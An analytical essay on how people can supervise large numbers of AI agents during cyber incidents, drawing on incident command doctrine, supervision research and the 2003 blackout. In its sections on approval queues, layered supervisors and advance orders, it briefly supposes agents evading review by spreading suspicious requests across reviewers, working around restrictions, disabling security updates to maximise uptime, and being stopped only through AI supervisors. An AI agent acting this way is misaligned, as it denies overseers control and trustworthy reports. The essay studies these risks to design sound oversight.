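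That judgement must account for the type of incident, the task, the hazards, and the distances between people and equipment. FEMA's *Appendix B* (2008), from an earlier edition of NIMS, allowed a span of up to ten in larger police operations. *Command and Management Under NIMS*, an older lesson, allowed exceptions mainly for lower-risk work and for crews working close together.

An overloaded supervisor can redistribute subordinates or appoint more supervisors. In the 2008 example, an operations chief has five units and three more are about to arrive. The chief creates two branches, each with a director, and then supervises two people instead of eight. Fire services also group five engines under a leader as a strike team, and only the leader reports upwards. The ratio therefore includes only direct reports, however many people work under each one. By that count, a company could put two hundred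 agents under one coordinating program and claim a span of one.

FEMA's four considerations aren't enough to set a span of control for agents. Distance hardly matters, because a supervisor can reach an agent on a server abroad as easily as one in the next room. Hazard is very important and depends on what each agent is permitted to do. An agent that can only read logs needs much less supervision than one that can disconnect a water plant's controls, so a single ratio for all agents would make little sense.

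### Hamilton, Urwick and the evidence

FEMA justifies the older range by saying that experience has shown it to work. The numbers are much older than the fires of 1970. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that the average person can effectively direct between three and six others. According to *Span of Control* (Rogers, 1972), a review for the US Army War College, he relied on military history and his own career. Hamilton thought that a chief with two subordinates would have too little to do, while six would give most chiefs a ten-hour day. He told of a politician who ran the wartime munitions ministry through seventeen sub-chiefs and nearly died of overwork. Hamilton recommended groups of three near the top of an organisation and six near the bottom, because people with smaller responsibilities need less of their chief's attention.

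V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, tried to provide a theoretical basis for this rule of thumb in a 1933 paper. *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011) reports that Lyndall Urwick, a prominent management writer, helped him with it. Urwick later reduced the theory to the principle that nobody can directly supervise more than five, or at most six, subordinates whose work interlocks. FEMA's ratio of one to five is close to Urwick's limit, but it omits his condition that the subordinates' work interlocks.

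Little evidence supported any of these figures. Luther Gulick, who edited the 1937 volume that reprinted Graicunas's paper, admitted in it that nobody had studied the question well enough to give a final answer. Simon complained in 1946 that advocates of a narrow span had proposed three, five and even eleven without explaining how they chose the number.

Businesses often ignored the advice. Rogers reports a 1951 survey of 100 large American companies in which more than half of the presidents had at least nine executives reporting to them, and one had 24. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) cites Joan Woodward's study of over 200 British industrial firms, in which first-line supervisors in mass production had an average of 50 workers and some had as many as 90. In the 678 Texas school districts that Meier and Bohte studied, there was an average of 13.8 teachers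 for each administrator but only 2.4 school administrators for each central office administrator.

Urwick still defended the narrow span in 1956. He argued that a wide span saves money on managers and pushes responsibility downwards, but that the confusion and indecision it causes often cost more than it saves. He may have been right about emergencies, where a fire officer has to follow several crews by radio and lives depend on it. A factory foreman with 90 workers on one assembly line has a much easier job. But decades of experience with fire crews can't establish how many AI agents one person can supervise.

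### Graicunas's count of relationships

Graicunas (1937) observed in *Relationship in Organization* that supervisors underestimate their load because they count only their own dealings with each subordinate. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has two direct relationships, one with each man. Dick behaves differently when Harry is present, and Harry when Dick is, so Tom's meetings with the pair add two more. Tom also has to consider what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which brings the total to six.

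For *n* subordinates the count has three parts:

- There are *n* direct relationships, one for each subordinate.
- There are *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships, because each subordinate has a view of every other.
- There are *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) group relationships. Each subordinate can meet the supervisor in the company of any combination of the other *n* − 1 people, and there are 2^(*n*−1) − 1 such combinations once the empty one is left out.

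Adding these gives *n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

A fifth subordinate adds 56 relationships to the existing 44. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and probably only four.

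Graicunas's arithmetic is correct, but the limit doesn't follow from it. He assumed that one person can handle at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the figures for four subordinates. He gave no evidence for this capacity, so he was assuming his conclusion. The total also depends on how one counts. If each pair and group counts only once, five subordinates produce 41 relationships instead of 100.

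The formula counts every relationship that could arise, including many that never will. Graicunas recognized this and made an exception for subordinates whose work does not overlap. For example, a British infantry division in the First World War had six officers reporting to its general, but three of them commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. If none of the subordinates' work overlaps, the cross and group relationships largely disappear, and the supervisor's load grows roughly in proportion to the number of subordinates, *n*.

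Applied to 200 AI agents, the full formula gives a 63-digit number, which is useless as a measure of a supervisor's workload. If each agent examines a different laptop and none can affect another's, the supervisor has 200 separate matters to deal with. That may still be too many, but the possible combinations of agents don't add to the work.

The only relationship that mattered between the hospital's security and availability agents was that both could change the same server's network connection. A commander could therefore reduce the supervisory load by assigning agents to separate systems and concentrating on the few places where their permissions overlap. Two hundred agents form 19,900 pairs, but a program can list the pairs that share a system far faster than a person could.

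Agents with separate assignments can still make the same mistake. Two hundred copies of the same model may misread the same log entry and isolate 200 healthy machines without exchanging any messages. Gulick thought a supervisor could manage more people if they all did the same work. Similarity also makes identical agents easier to supervise, but it makes them likely to fail together.

### Fan-out

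Researchers who study robot supervision use the term fan-out for the number of automated units one person can supervise without performance falling. They estimate it from how much attention each unit needs. A formula that Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed in the early 2000s uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to set it up for the next stretch.

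Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can search for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it searches, its supervisor has time to deal with four other drones, so the fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5.

That assumes the supervisor turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice, drones wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, has to remember what this one was doing, or has not noticed the problem. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added this waiting time to the interaction time. With 30 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3. In their simulation of drone control, allowing for waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest cause was operators losing track of the situation. Even when the drones acted unless the operator objected, which should have shortened the queues, capacity was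 36% lower than in a model without waiting.

Spans have varied widely across experiments with human operators. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and watching for system failures. Spoken alerts and an autopilot both improved overall performance by reducing interference between tasks. When pilots had to fly manually, even a second drone was a considerable burden.

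Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested a more automated task. In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, performance fell on three measures and the operators understood the situation less well. The researchers suggested that performance drops markedly once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

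Julie Adams and colleagues (2023) studied a US military field exercise in which one person commanded a swarm of about 100 ground robots and drones. The commander gave orders to groups of robots instead of steering each one. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. This was a demonstration by one expert team, so it doesn't establish that one person can generally supervise that many robots safely.

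These spans run from two to a hundred, depending largely on how much the person had to do for each machine. AI agents that need little help would therefore seem to allow a very wide span. If an agent works for an hour and then needs five minutes of attention, its fan-out is 60 ÷ 5 + 1 = 13. If a better model can work for eight hours before needing the same five minutes, the fan-out rises to 97.

But the supervisor's control has not improved to match. Fan-out measures whether the machines keep working, and an agent can keep working after misunderstanding its task. An agent left alone for eight hours may take thousands of actions before anyone looks at it. For control, the relevant time is how long an agent could act before it caused serious harm. That may be a few seconds for an agent that can delete backups, and much longer for one that can only draft reports. A commander who uses the formula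 should therefore set the neglect time according to what the agent is allowed to do.

### The approval queue

Many companies try to keep control by requiring approval before an agent does anything risky. The supervisor then decides on requests instead of watching a screen, but the requests form a queue.

Suppose 200 responding agents each ask for approval once every ten minutes. A single reviewer would receive 20 requests a minute, or one every three seconds. If a person needs 30 seconds to read a request, check the system it concerns and decide, the response needs ten reviewers.

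Ten reviewers is the bare minimum, because it leaves all of them busy all the time. Requests arrive unevenly, and a team with no spare time never catches up after a rush. If reviewers are busy 70% of the time, as Cummings and Guerlain suggested, the same work needs 15 people. If all 200 agents then detect the same intruder and each sends one extra request, the 15 reviewers need 20 minutes to clear the backlog, because they can handle 30 requests a minute, only ten more than normally arrive. An agent waiting for permission to isolate a machine would be idle when isolation was most useful.

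If reviewers share a queue and each request goes to whoever is free, nobody sees everything that one agent is doing. An agent could ask one reviewer for permission to copy a database and another for permission to open a connection to an outside server, and each request might look reasonable on its own. Applying unity of command could mean assigning each of the ten reviewers 20 particular agents. That makes patterns easier to notice, but one reviewer may be overwhelmed while another has nothing to do.

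It is also unclear whether people use their 30 seconds well. The best recent figures come from programmers, who approve agents' requests all day. Anthropic, an AI company, said in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. This could be sensible, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. But a user who approved everything without reading would also give the same answer as a typical user more than nine times out of ten.

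A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That may be a good way to supervise one coding agent whose work is easy to undo, but a reviewer can't watch 20 agents this way during a cyber attack. Neither statistic measures how many harmful requests people approve, which is what a commander would most want to know.

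Harmful requests might also be so rare that reviewers struggle to stay attentive. If one request in 500 were harmful, each of the ten reviewers, handling 120 requests an hour, would meet a harmful one about once every four hours. After approving hundreds of harmless requests in a row, reviewers have little reason to expect the next one to be different, which is why people in the software industry speak of approval fatigue.

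Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that, to intervene, a human overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to change it. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility but lack the power to prevent harm. A reviewer with three seconds per request can refuse requests but has no time to understand them, so the reviewer's approval mainly serves to assign blame afterwards.

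Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for trends in the data and redesign or retrain the system. An incident commander needs something in between, such as a display that compares the number of machines the agents isolated in the last minute with the usual number. This could reveal a mass error that no single request would. Approvals would still be useful for rare and irreversible actions, where a person could spend several minutes on each. For everything else, agents would need either permission in advance or narrower powers.

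None of this restrains a misbehaving agent that has found a way to act without requesting approval, because an approval queue covers only the actions that another program forces the agent to submit.

### Adding layers

When one person has too many subordinates, ICS adds another layer of supervisors, which works well in theory. Firehouse's *The Ten Command-ments of Intelligent & Safe Fireground Operations* illustrates how a commander can have 125 teams at work without anyone exceeding a span of five. The commander directs five branch directors, each of them directs five supervisors, and each supervisor directs five team leaders.

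A large company could easily put 1,200 agents to work in an incident. At one to five, they would need 240 first-line supervisors. Those would need 48 supervisors of their own, then ten, then two, then one person at the top. The total is 301 supervisors on five levels. Wider spans reduce the number quickly:

| Agents per supervisor | Supervisors for 1,200 agents | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 301 | 5 |
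| 10 | 135 | 4 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |

Few companies could find 301 qualified people in the middle of the night, let alone a second shift to relieve them. Most of the supervisors would therefore be AI agents. If people filled the top three levels, 13 people would oversee 288 AI supervisors, which would direct the 1,200 agents working on the servers. No human would give those 1,200 agents orders or read their reports directly.

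Layers also slow decisions. Simon contrasted the proverb favouring narrow spans with an opposite one, that an organisation works best when a matter passes through as few levels as possible before someone acts on it. In a large organisation with narrow spans, two people in different branches who disagree have to take the matter up to their first common superior and then wait for the decision to come down. If each of the five levels spent 30 seconds on a question, a decision from the top would take two and a half minutes. AI supervisors could pass questions on faster, but the human levels would remain slow, so designers seeking speed would be under pressure to have as much as possible settled below those levels.

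The person at the top would also depend on a long chain of summaries. In the five-level structure, that person has only two direct subordinates, so the work of 1,200 agents arrives as two reports. Four supervisors stand between an agent and the top. If each passes on 90% of the serious problems reported to it, only about 66% would reach the top, assuming that their omissions are independent. If all the AI supervisors run on the same model, they may tend to miss the same kinds of problems, and the second will probably overlook what the first overlooked.

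ICS has always accepted that the commander at a large wildfire does not know what each crew is doing and relies on division supervisors to decide for themselves. But those supervisors are experienced people who understand why the commander wants something done and who may be in danger themselves if they get it wrong. An AI supervisor can coordinate well without giving the commander the same reasons to trust it.

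The person at the top still has authority over the agents' objectives and permissions, and over whether they run at all. That could be a good deal of power, but only if the person can exercise it without going through the layers. An order to stop depends on the cooperation of the 288 AI supervisors it passes through, so the person needs a command that cancels the agents' credentials directly. The person also needs to be able to open any agent's log and compare it with the summary that came up the chain. A few such checks every hour would not catch most errors, but they could show whether the summaries were reliable. People who never make these checks may gradually lose the skill to judge the summaries.

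### Teams made up entirely of agents

If agents are going to supervise other agents, it matters whether they work well in a hierarchy. Liu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models*, tested this with a card game that security teams use for training. Five defenders had ten turns to uncover four hidden stages of a cyber attack by choosing investigative procedures, and a 20-sided die decided whether each attempt worked. All the players were GPT-4o agents. Liu compared six structures: teams with a leader, teams without one, and mixed teams of experts and beginners, each tested with generalists and with specialists.

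Each of the six structures played 20 games and won between 12 and 14. Liu credited clear leadership for some of the better results, but generalists without a leader won 13 games, the same number as specialists with a leader. Differences of one or two games could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer any of the structures.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran a much larger comparison, with more than 20,000 task runs, teams of 4 to 256 agents and eight models, most of them newer than GPT-4o. In the centralised version, one agent assigned roles to all the others, which then worked at the same time. In the sequential version, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each read its predecessors' finished work before choosing its own role or deciding to contribute nothing. With the strongest model tested, sequential teams of 16 agents scored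 14% higher than centralised ones on complex planning tasks, and they scored 12% higher with two other models.

The winning teams still followed an order that a person had fixed, although Dochkina presents the result as self-organising agents outperforming designed structures. When agents had full autonomy and all decided at once, they scored lowest, at 0.503, compared with 0.640 for the centralised teams and 0.724 for the sequential ones. They often duplicated one another's roles because they could not see what the others were doing. A weaker model also did better with fixed roles than when it could choose freely. Other AI models graded all the work, and the tasks were synthetic.

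The centralised teams had only one coordinator and one layer below it, so the experiment did not test a hierarchy like the five levels in the 1,200-agent example. The sequential method would also be too slow for a fast incident with many agents, because each agent has to wait for the one before it. On simple tasks, quality did not improve when teams grew from 64 agents to 256, and at 256 about 45% of the agents chose to do nothing. The easiest way for a commander to keep the span of control manageable may therefore be to start fewer agents.

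Both experiments measured how well the agents did the task, but neither put a person in charge or measured whether anyone could have noticed and reversed a bad decision. A structure can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. In Dochkina's trials, teams of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names, choosing new ones for each task. Dochkina regards fixed roles as a human limitation that agents don't share. That may be true, but a human supervisor still has it. ICS gives people standard titles partly so that a commander who has just arrived knows whom to ask about water supplies. A commander facing eight agents with newly invented roles would have to work that out again for every task, even if the agents' combined answer was excellent.

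Dochkina proposes that only people set an organisation's mission and values. The system could propose changes to standards and auditing, subject to human approval, and could adjust its own coordination methods freely. Nobody has tested this arrangement. In a useful trial, one person would supervise several hundred agents, one of which had been secretly instructed to do something harmful, and researchers would measure how long the person took to find and stop it. Repeating the trial with two and then five layers of supervisors would show whether the extra layers helped the person in charge or only the agents.

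## Orders given in advance for actions too fast to approve

If people cannot approve an agent's actions in time, they must decide beforehand which actions it may take. Fire services have the same problem with human crews. A crew that asked for permission every time the fire moved would often be too late, and its requests would fill the commander's radio channel. Under ICS, many decisions are therefore made before the crew sets out.

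### From an official to a crew

The chief elected official is responsible for protecting the public in most US jurisdictions, and the chief executive has that responsibility in a company. Few of these people know how to run an emergency, so they give stated powers to an incident commander through a delegation of authority. A fire chief rarely needs a delegation for a house fire, because the job already includes the power to command there. According to FEMA's *Basic Incident Command System for Initial Response*, commanders need one when the incident is outside their jurisdiction, exceeds their existing powers, or falls under a law that requires a delegation.

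The document should state the legal and financial limits, the reports the official expects, the agency's priorities and the conditions the commander must achieve before leaving. FEMA's sample letter grants "full authority and responsibility for managing the incident activities", within agency policy. The grant lasts until the incident ends, a relief commander takes over or the official removes the commander for cause. The official keeps ultimate responsibility.

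FEMA's course uses the example of a crashed truck leaking hazardous material towards a river. With a few invented details, it shows how an order passes down the chain of command. A county executive signs a delegation to a commander from the next county, with a spending limit of $200,000. The commander sets the objective of stopping the spread into the river by 6 p.m. and chooses barriers as the strategy. The operations section picks the tactic, a dam of absorbent material between the truck and the creek below it. The incident action plan for that operational period records who will build the dam, how they will communicate and what to do if someone is hurt. Finally, a crew leader receives a briefing with a task (build the dam along the ditch), a purpose (protect the creek) and an end state (no liquid getting past the dam by 6 p.m.).

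The order becomes more specific at each step, but the executive does not choose barriers and the commander does not choose where the crew digs. Suppose the crew finds a drainage pipe that carries the liquid underneath the ditch. If its leader knows the purpose of the order as well as the task, they can block the pipe and report the change instead of building a useless dam. Fire services call the purpose and end state together the "commander's intent". Johnson's *Mission command*, a fire officer's account of the army doctrine behind the idea, describes "disciplined initiative" as acting without orders, or when existing orders no longer fit. Johnson adds that this depends on trust, because subordinates who fear criticism will wait for instructions and miss their chance to act.

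Commanders set trigger points for decisions that they do not want anyone to debate at the time. A commander might order a crew in advance to withdraw if the wind turns towards them, or order a town to evacuate when a wildfire crosses a certain ridge. Planners choose the ridge based on how long the evacuation takes. If clearing the town takes three hours and the fire could advance two miles an hour, the trigger has to be at least six miles away. Similarly, if a person needs ten minutes to respond to a warning about an AI agent, the warning has to come at least ten minutes before the harm. When the harm would follow within seconds, no trigger can leave enough time for a person to respond, so the order has to be one that a machine can carry out alone.

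### Load shedding and the blackout of 2003

Power companies have given machines such orders for decades. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 60 hertz. If it drops too far, other generators disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, relays at substations measure the frequency and cut off blocks of customers when it falls to a set level, which is called automatic load shedding. Engineers decide months or years earlier at what frequency each relay acts and which neighbourhoods lose power. Control room operators can also cut customers off manually. In 2003, the policies of NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, called for every grid operator to have both a manual and an automatic programme.

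The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. At 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm software in its control room failed, and the operators did not notice. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three main transmission lines touched trees and shut down, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring grid companies and power stations called to report trouble. FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms, and one suggested that it was "somebody else's problem". At 3:46 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant called for the third time to warn that the plant was about to disconnect.

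A fourth main line, from Sammis to Star, failed at 4:05:57. Within seven minutes, the blackout spread across much of the northeastern United States and Canada and shut down 263 power plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand in the Cleveland-Akron area before the fourth line failed could have averted the blackout. Customers using about 600 megawatts lost power anyway as local lines collapsed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* gives higher figures because it estimated the cut needed to halt the spreading failures in northeastern Ohio, not just to save that one line. NERC put the amount at 2,000 megawatts after the third line failed and 2,500 after a substation failure about 17 minutes later, an increase of roughly 30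 megawatts per minute of delay.

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers, and the company's written procedures for overloaded lines and low voltage included instructions to do so. But for most of the afternoon the operators did not know their system was in that condition, and NERC found that the company had no specific criteria for declaring an emergency. The operators also could not have acted quickly, because few of the switches worked by remote control and staff would have had to go out and disconnect most customers by hand.

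The frequency relays could not make up for this because Ohio was still connected to the rest of the eastern grid, which held the frequency near normal while the local voltage sank. Relays that respond to low voltage might have worked, since the voltage at the Star substation had fallen to 90.8% of normal and the investigators considered 95% the lowest acceptable level. But FirstEnergy had no adequate automatic low-voltage scheme in the area.

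Authority granted in advance therefore needs a measurable trigger. If the instruction is to cut load in an emergency, someone still has to recognise the emergency, and FirstEnergy's operators failed to do so for most of an hour. The trigger also has to measure the condition that calls for the action, and it should not depend on the same screens as the people it backs up.

### Grants for responding agents

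A commander could write similar advance orders for responding agents. The commander would first sort the possible actions by how easily someone can reverse them, how many people and machines they affect, and whether they change a physical process such as the flow of water. An action's worst rating on these three criteria should determine its class. Deleting one log file affects only one machine and no physical process, but nobody can undo it, and the file may be the only record of how the intruder got in. The number of people and machines affected must also be counted across repeated actions, because isolating every laptop, even one at a time, would close the office.

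Each class of action that the agent may take without approval needs a trigger that permits it, a limit on how often or how widely the agent may use it, an expiry, and a named person who is accountable for allowing it. That person need not be awake when the agent acts, but must be able to defend the decision to allow the action.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguish four ways to divide work between people and an AI system. With a human out of the loop, the system acts within constraints people have set, but without their routine involvement. With a human on the loop, it acts while a person watches and can interrupt. With a human in the loop, it cannot act until a person approves. With a human in command, people set the goals, the limits and the thresholds for calling in someone senior. Sharma and Pursiainen expect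 one system to use several of these modes at once. Incident command corresponds to the human-in-command mode, because the commander can decide which of the other three applies to each kind of action.

The choice depends on the cost of waiting as well as the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *H* the extra harm if the agent waits for a person, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

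*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

The agent should act on slight evidence if waiting would do serious harm and a mistake would do little. When a mistake would do serious harm and a person can respond quickly, it should wait for that person unless it is nearly certain.

### Ransomware at a water utility

A hypothetical water utility has 150 office laptops, four administrator accounts and a set of pump controllers, small computers that start and stop the pumps. At 3:10 on a Sunday morning, ransomware begins encrypting files on one laptop, and the number of infected laptops doubles every three minutes. The engineer on call needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and approve a response. By then, 32 laptops are infected. An AI agent that isolates an infected machine within 20 seconds might limit the infection to one or two laptops.

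Suppose that isolating a healthy laptop wastes one hour of someone's work, and that waiting for the engineer during a real attack would add 49 hours of repairs. The formula gives 1 ÷ 50, so the agent should isolate the laptop if it thinks the chance of a real attack is above 2%. Disconnecting a pump controller by mistake could empty a tank or overflow it, and a fall in pressure can leave hydrants dry and draw dirty water into the pipes. If that mistake does as much harm as losing 900 hours of work, and a short wait for the operator on duty does as much as losing 100, the agent would have to be more than 90% certain that the attack is real. An agent can also misjudge its own certainty, which is another reason to leave that decision to the operator.

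The utility's grants might look like this:

| Action | Trigger | Limit | Expiry | Human part | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | A program is encrypting files or contacting a known attacker | 20 laptops in six hours, and none that exchange data with the plant | Six hours after first use | No approval; a report afterwards | Head of IT |
| Disable an administrator's account | Someone is using the account to spread the program or switch off backups | One account until a manager responds, and never the emergency account | One hour after first use | Immediate notice to a manager, who can restore the account | Head of security |
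| Disconnect a pump controller | The operator on duty orders it | One controller, with someone ready to run the pump by hand | After one disconnection | An order before the agent acts | Plant manager |

The agent isolates the first laptop 20 seconds after the encryption starts. Two minutes later it finds the intruder using an administrator's account to reach other machines, disables the account and phones the manager on call. It has to phone because an email might go unread until Monday. If the manager does not answer, the account stays disabled, but the agent is not allowed to disable a second one. If the account turns out to belong to a contractor doing weekend maintenance, the manager can restore it in a minute. The agent has no control over the emergency account, so that it cannot lock out the people who would correct it.

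At 3:20 the agent finds a suspicious connection to a pump controller. It shows the evidence to the plant's operator, prepares the disconnection and waits. The operator checks the tank level, sends a colleague to the pump and gives the order, or decides that keeping the pump running matters more to the town than removing the intruder. The decision is the operator's because the operator knows what the pump is doing, even if the head of security may know more about ransomware.

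When the six hours are up, the agent should lose its power to isolate more laptops, but any it has already isolated should stay offline. Otherwise infected machines would reconnect when the grant expired. By then the incident commander should have an action plan that replaces the standing grants with new ones for the next operational period.

### What officials and researchers recommend

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend many of the same elements in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. System designers or operators, not agents, should decide which actions need human approval. High-impact actions and any request to delete logs should wait for approval. An agent should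 delegate its powers only with an expiry timer and a record of who granted what. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because attackers can exploit outdated approvals.

They are more cautious than the hypothetical water utility, since they want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Isolating a laptop probably qualifies. Disabling an administrator's account is harder to defend, even though a manager can reverse it quickly, and a careful utility would require approval until it had several months of records on the agent's false alarms. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise suggested in its July advice on cyber defence that organisations start with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and wider powers.

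The advice is stricter for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US agency CISA and its domestic and foreign partners, concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. It also advises them to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. This works only if staff can still run the plant by hand, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode that skill.

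Sharma and Pursiainen seem to disagree, because they accept full automation for tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds. But the two positions are compatible if the automated device is a relay or a short program whose responses engineers can test exhaustively. Engineers can't test a language model that way, and it would also be too slow.

Software researchers have started to write trigger points for agents. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), each rule has a trigger, a check and a remedy. One example applies whenever an agent runs Python code. The agent checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder, and if so, it deletes the copy and looks for others. It then abandons its original task and drafts a new rule to block similar plans in future. Across tests with coding agents, embodied agents and agents that operate a computer, the system detected more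 than 90% of incidents and remedied more than 95%.

These are good results for an agent that makes honest mistakes. But the check comes after the action, so the method is suitable only when the damage is reversible. The agent also judges whether an incident has occurred, so the method is a poor defence against an agent that is working around its restrictions.

When the agent itself is at fault, advance orders have to go to the people and programs around it. The six agencies recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, a software company could authorise a separate program to revoke a coding agent's credentials as soon as the agent contacts a system outside its assignment. If stopping the agent would be dangerous, the organisation would need a tested fallback first. Someone also needs the power to order an emergency shutdown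 when no automatic restriction has been triggered.

### In charge in name only

Critics could say that such a scheme leaves people in charge in name only. For example, the head of IT might sign the grant in March, and the agent might isolate 20 laptops one night in October while the head of IT is asleep. The head of IT would then have to answer for 20 decisions that no human made.

People may defer to a machine even when they are present. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College wargame of July 18, 2025, in which a team asked an AI system built on GPT-4o for a plan. The plan ignored resource limits. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the model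 was already more than a year old. Still, the same thing could happen with advance orders if managers ask an AI system to draft an agent's limits and contribute only their approval because the limits look sensible.

Choosing the limits is itself an act of command, which is the reply to the critics. The engineers who set a load-shedding relay decide which neighbourhoods will lose power, and they can make sure that the hospital is not among them. They have weeks to decide, while an operator in a collapsing grid may have seconds. At the water utility, a limit of 20 laptops means that a faulty agent cannot close the whole office, but a fast attack could outrun the agent. With a limit of 100, the agent could keep up with a faster attack, but a faulty agent could close the whole office. Someone has to weigh these dangers against each other, as a fire commander does when sending most of the crews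 to one side of a fire.

This reply is convincing when the person who signs understands the choice, is free to refuse it and can change the limits during the incident. A manager who accepts a vendor's default settings unread meets none of these conditions in practice. The utility could test understanding at little expense by having the head of IT predict, before signing, what the agent will do in ten simulated attacks and then watch the simulations. Someone who gets half the predictions wrong isn't ready to grant the authority.

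### What the plan did not foresee

Even a manager who understands every limit can decide in advance only about the situations they foresee. FirstEnergy updated its plan for cutting demand every year, but the plan was for energy shortages. On August 14 the problem was that the company's remaining lines could not safely carry the power.

The water utility could fail in a similar way. Suppose a control screen at the treatment plant breaks on Friday and technicians replace it with an office laptop. The agent is not allowed to isolate laptops that exchange data with the plant, but it recognises them from an inventory, which nobody updates over the weekend. On Sunday the agent detects the ransomware on that laptop and isolates the laptop, as its orders allow, so the operator can no longer see the chlorine level. It would be odd to say that the head of IT had commanded this.

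Sharma and Pursiainen argue that complex infrastructure will always produce such surprises, even with better technology. When no adequate rule exists, an automated system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Human control can't fully solve this problem, because stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis.

Planners and their software can also miss the same thing. In another War College exercise, students drew up a US response to a Chinese cyber attack. Their proposals left out Taiwan, and the AI system did not bring it up. The exercise shows why asking a model to review a plan may not reveal what the planners forgot, but one exercise with GPT-4o is far too little evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent.

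ICS relies on the commander's intent in these situations, as when the crew leader finds the drainage pipe. The six agencies recommend nearly the opposite for agents, which should stop and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. The agencies have good reason, since an agent can pursue a stated purpose in a way its author would reject. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require restarts.

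A reasonable compromise would be to tell the agent the purpose of its orders but let it use that knowledge only to do less than they allow. An agent that knows the plant must keep supplying safe water could notice the chlorine readings on the laptop, leave it connected and call the operator. It could not use the same purpose to justify disconnecting a pump. This rule would prevent some useful improvisation, and the ransomware would keep spreading while the agent waited for an answer. The utility would accept the delay because it can estimate how long that would last but can't predict what an improvising agent would do.

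### Automatic responses that set each other off

The last of FirstEnergy's four main lines was carrying more than 120% of its rated load at low voltage when its protective relays reacted as they would to a short circuit and disconnected it. A tree did not cause this failure. The relays worked as their settings required, but the disconnection sent the power elsewhere, overloading other equipment, which then disconnected as well. Nobody had chosen the combined result of the settings people had selected for each relay. NERC later called for more study of relays of this type and of how load shedding works together with the devices that protect generators.

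AI agents could produce a similar chain. A security agent isolates a server. A monitoring agent from another vendor loses contact with it, treats the silence as a sign of attack and isolates neighboring machines. A third agent loses contact with several machines and does the same. The six agencies describe a related scenario in which agents keep handing one another ambiguous tasks until the system is overloaded, and then accept each other's invented results as true.

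Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many further actions each action provokes on average. If the number is 0.8, one false alarm leads to five actions in total, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5. If it is 1.2, the total reaches 32 after ten further rounds and keeps growing until something stops it. A small change in the agents' sensitivity can therefore turn a nuisance into an outage, and testing each agent separately would not reveal this risk.

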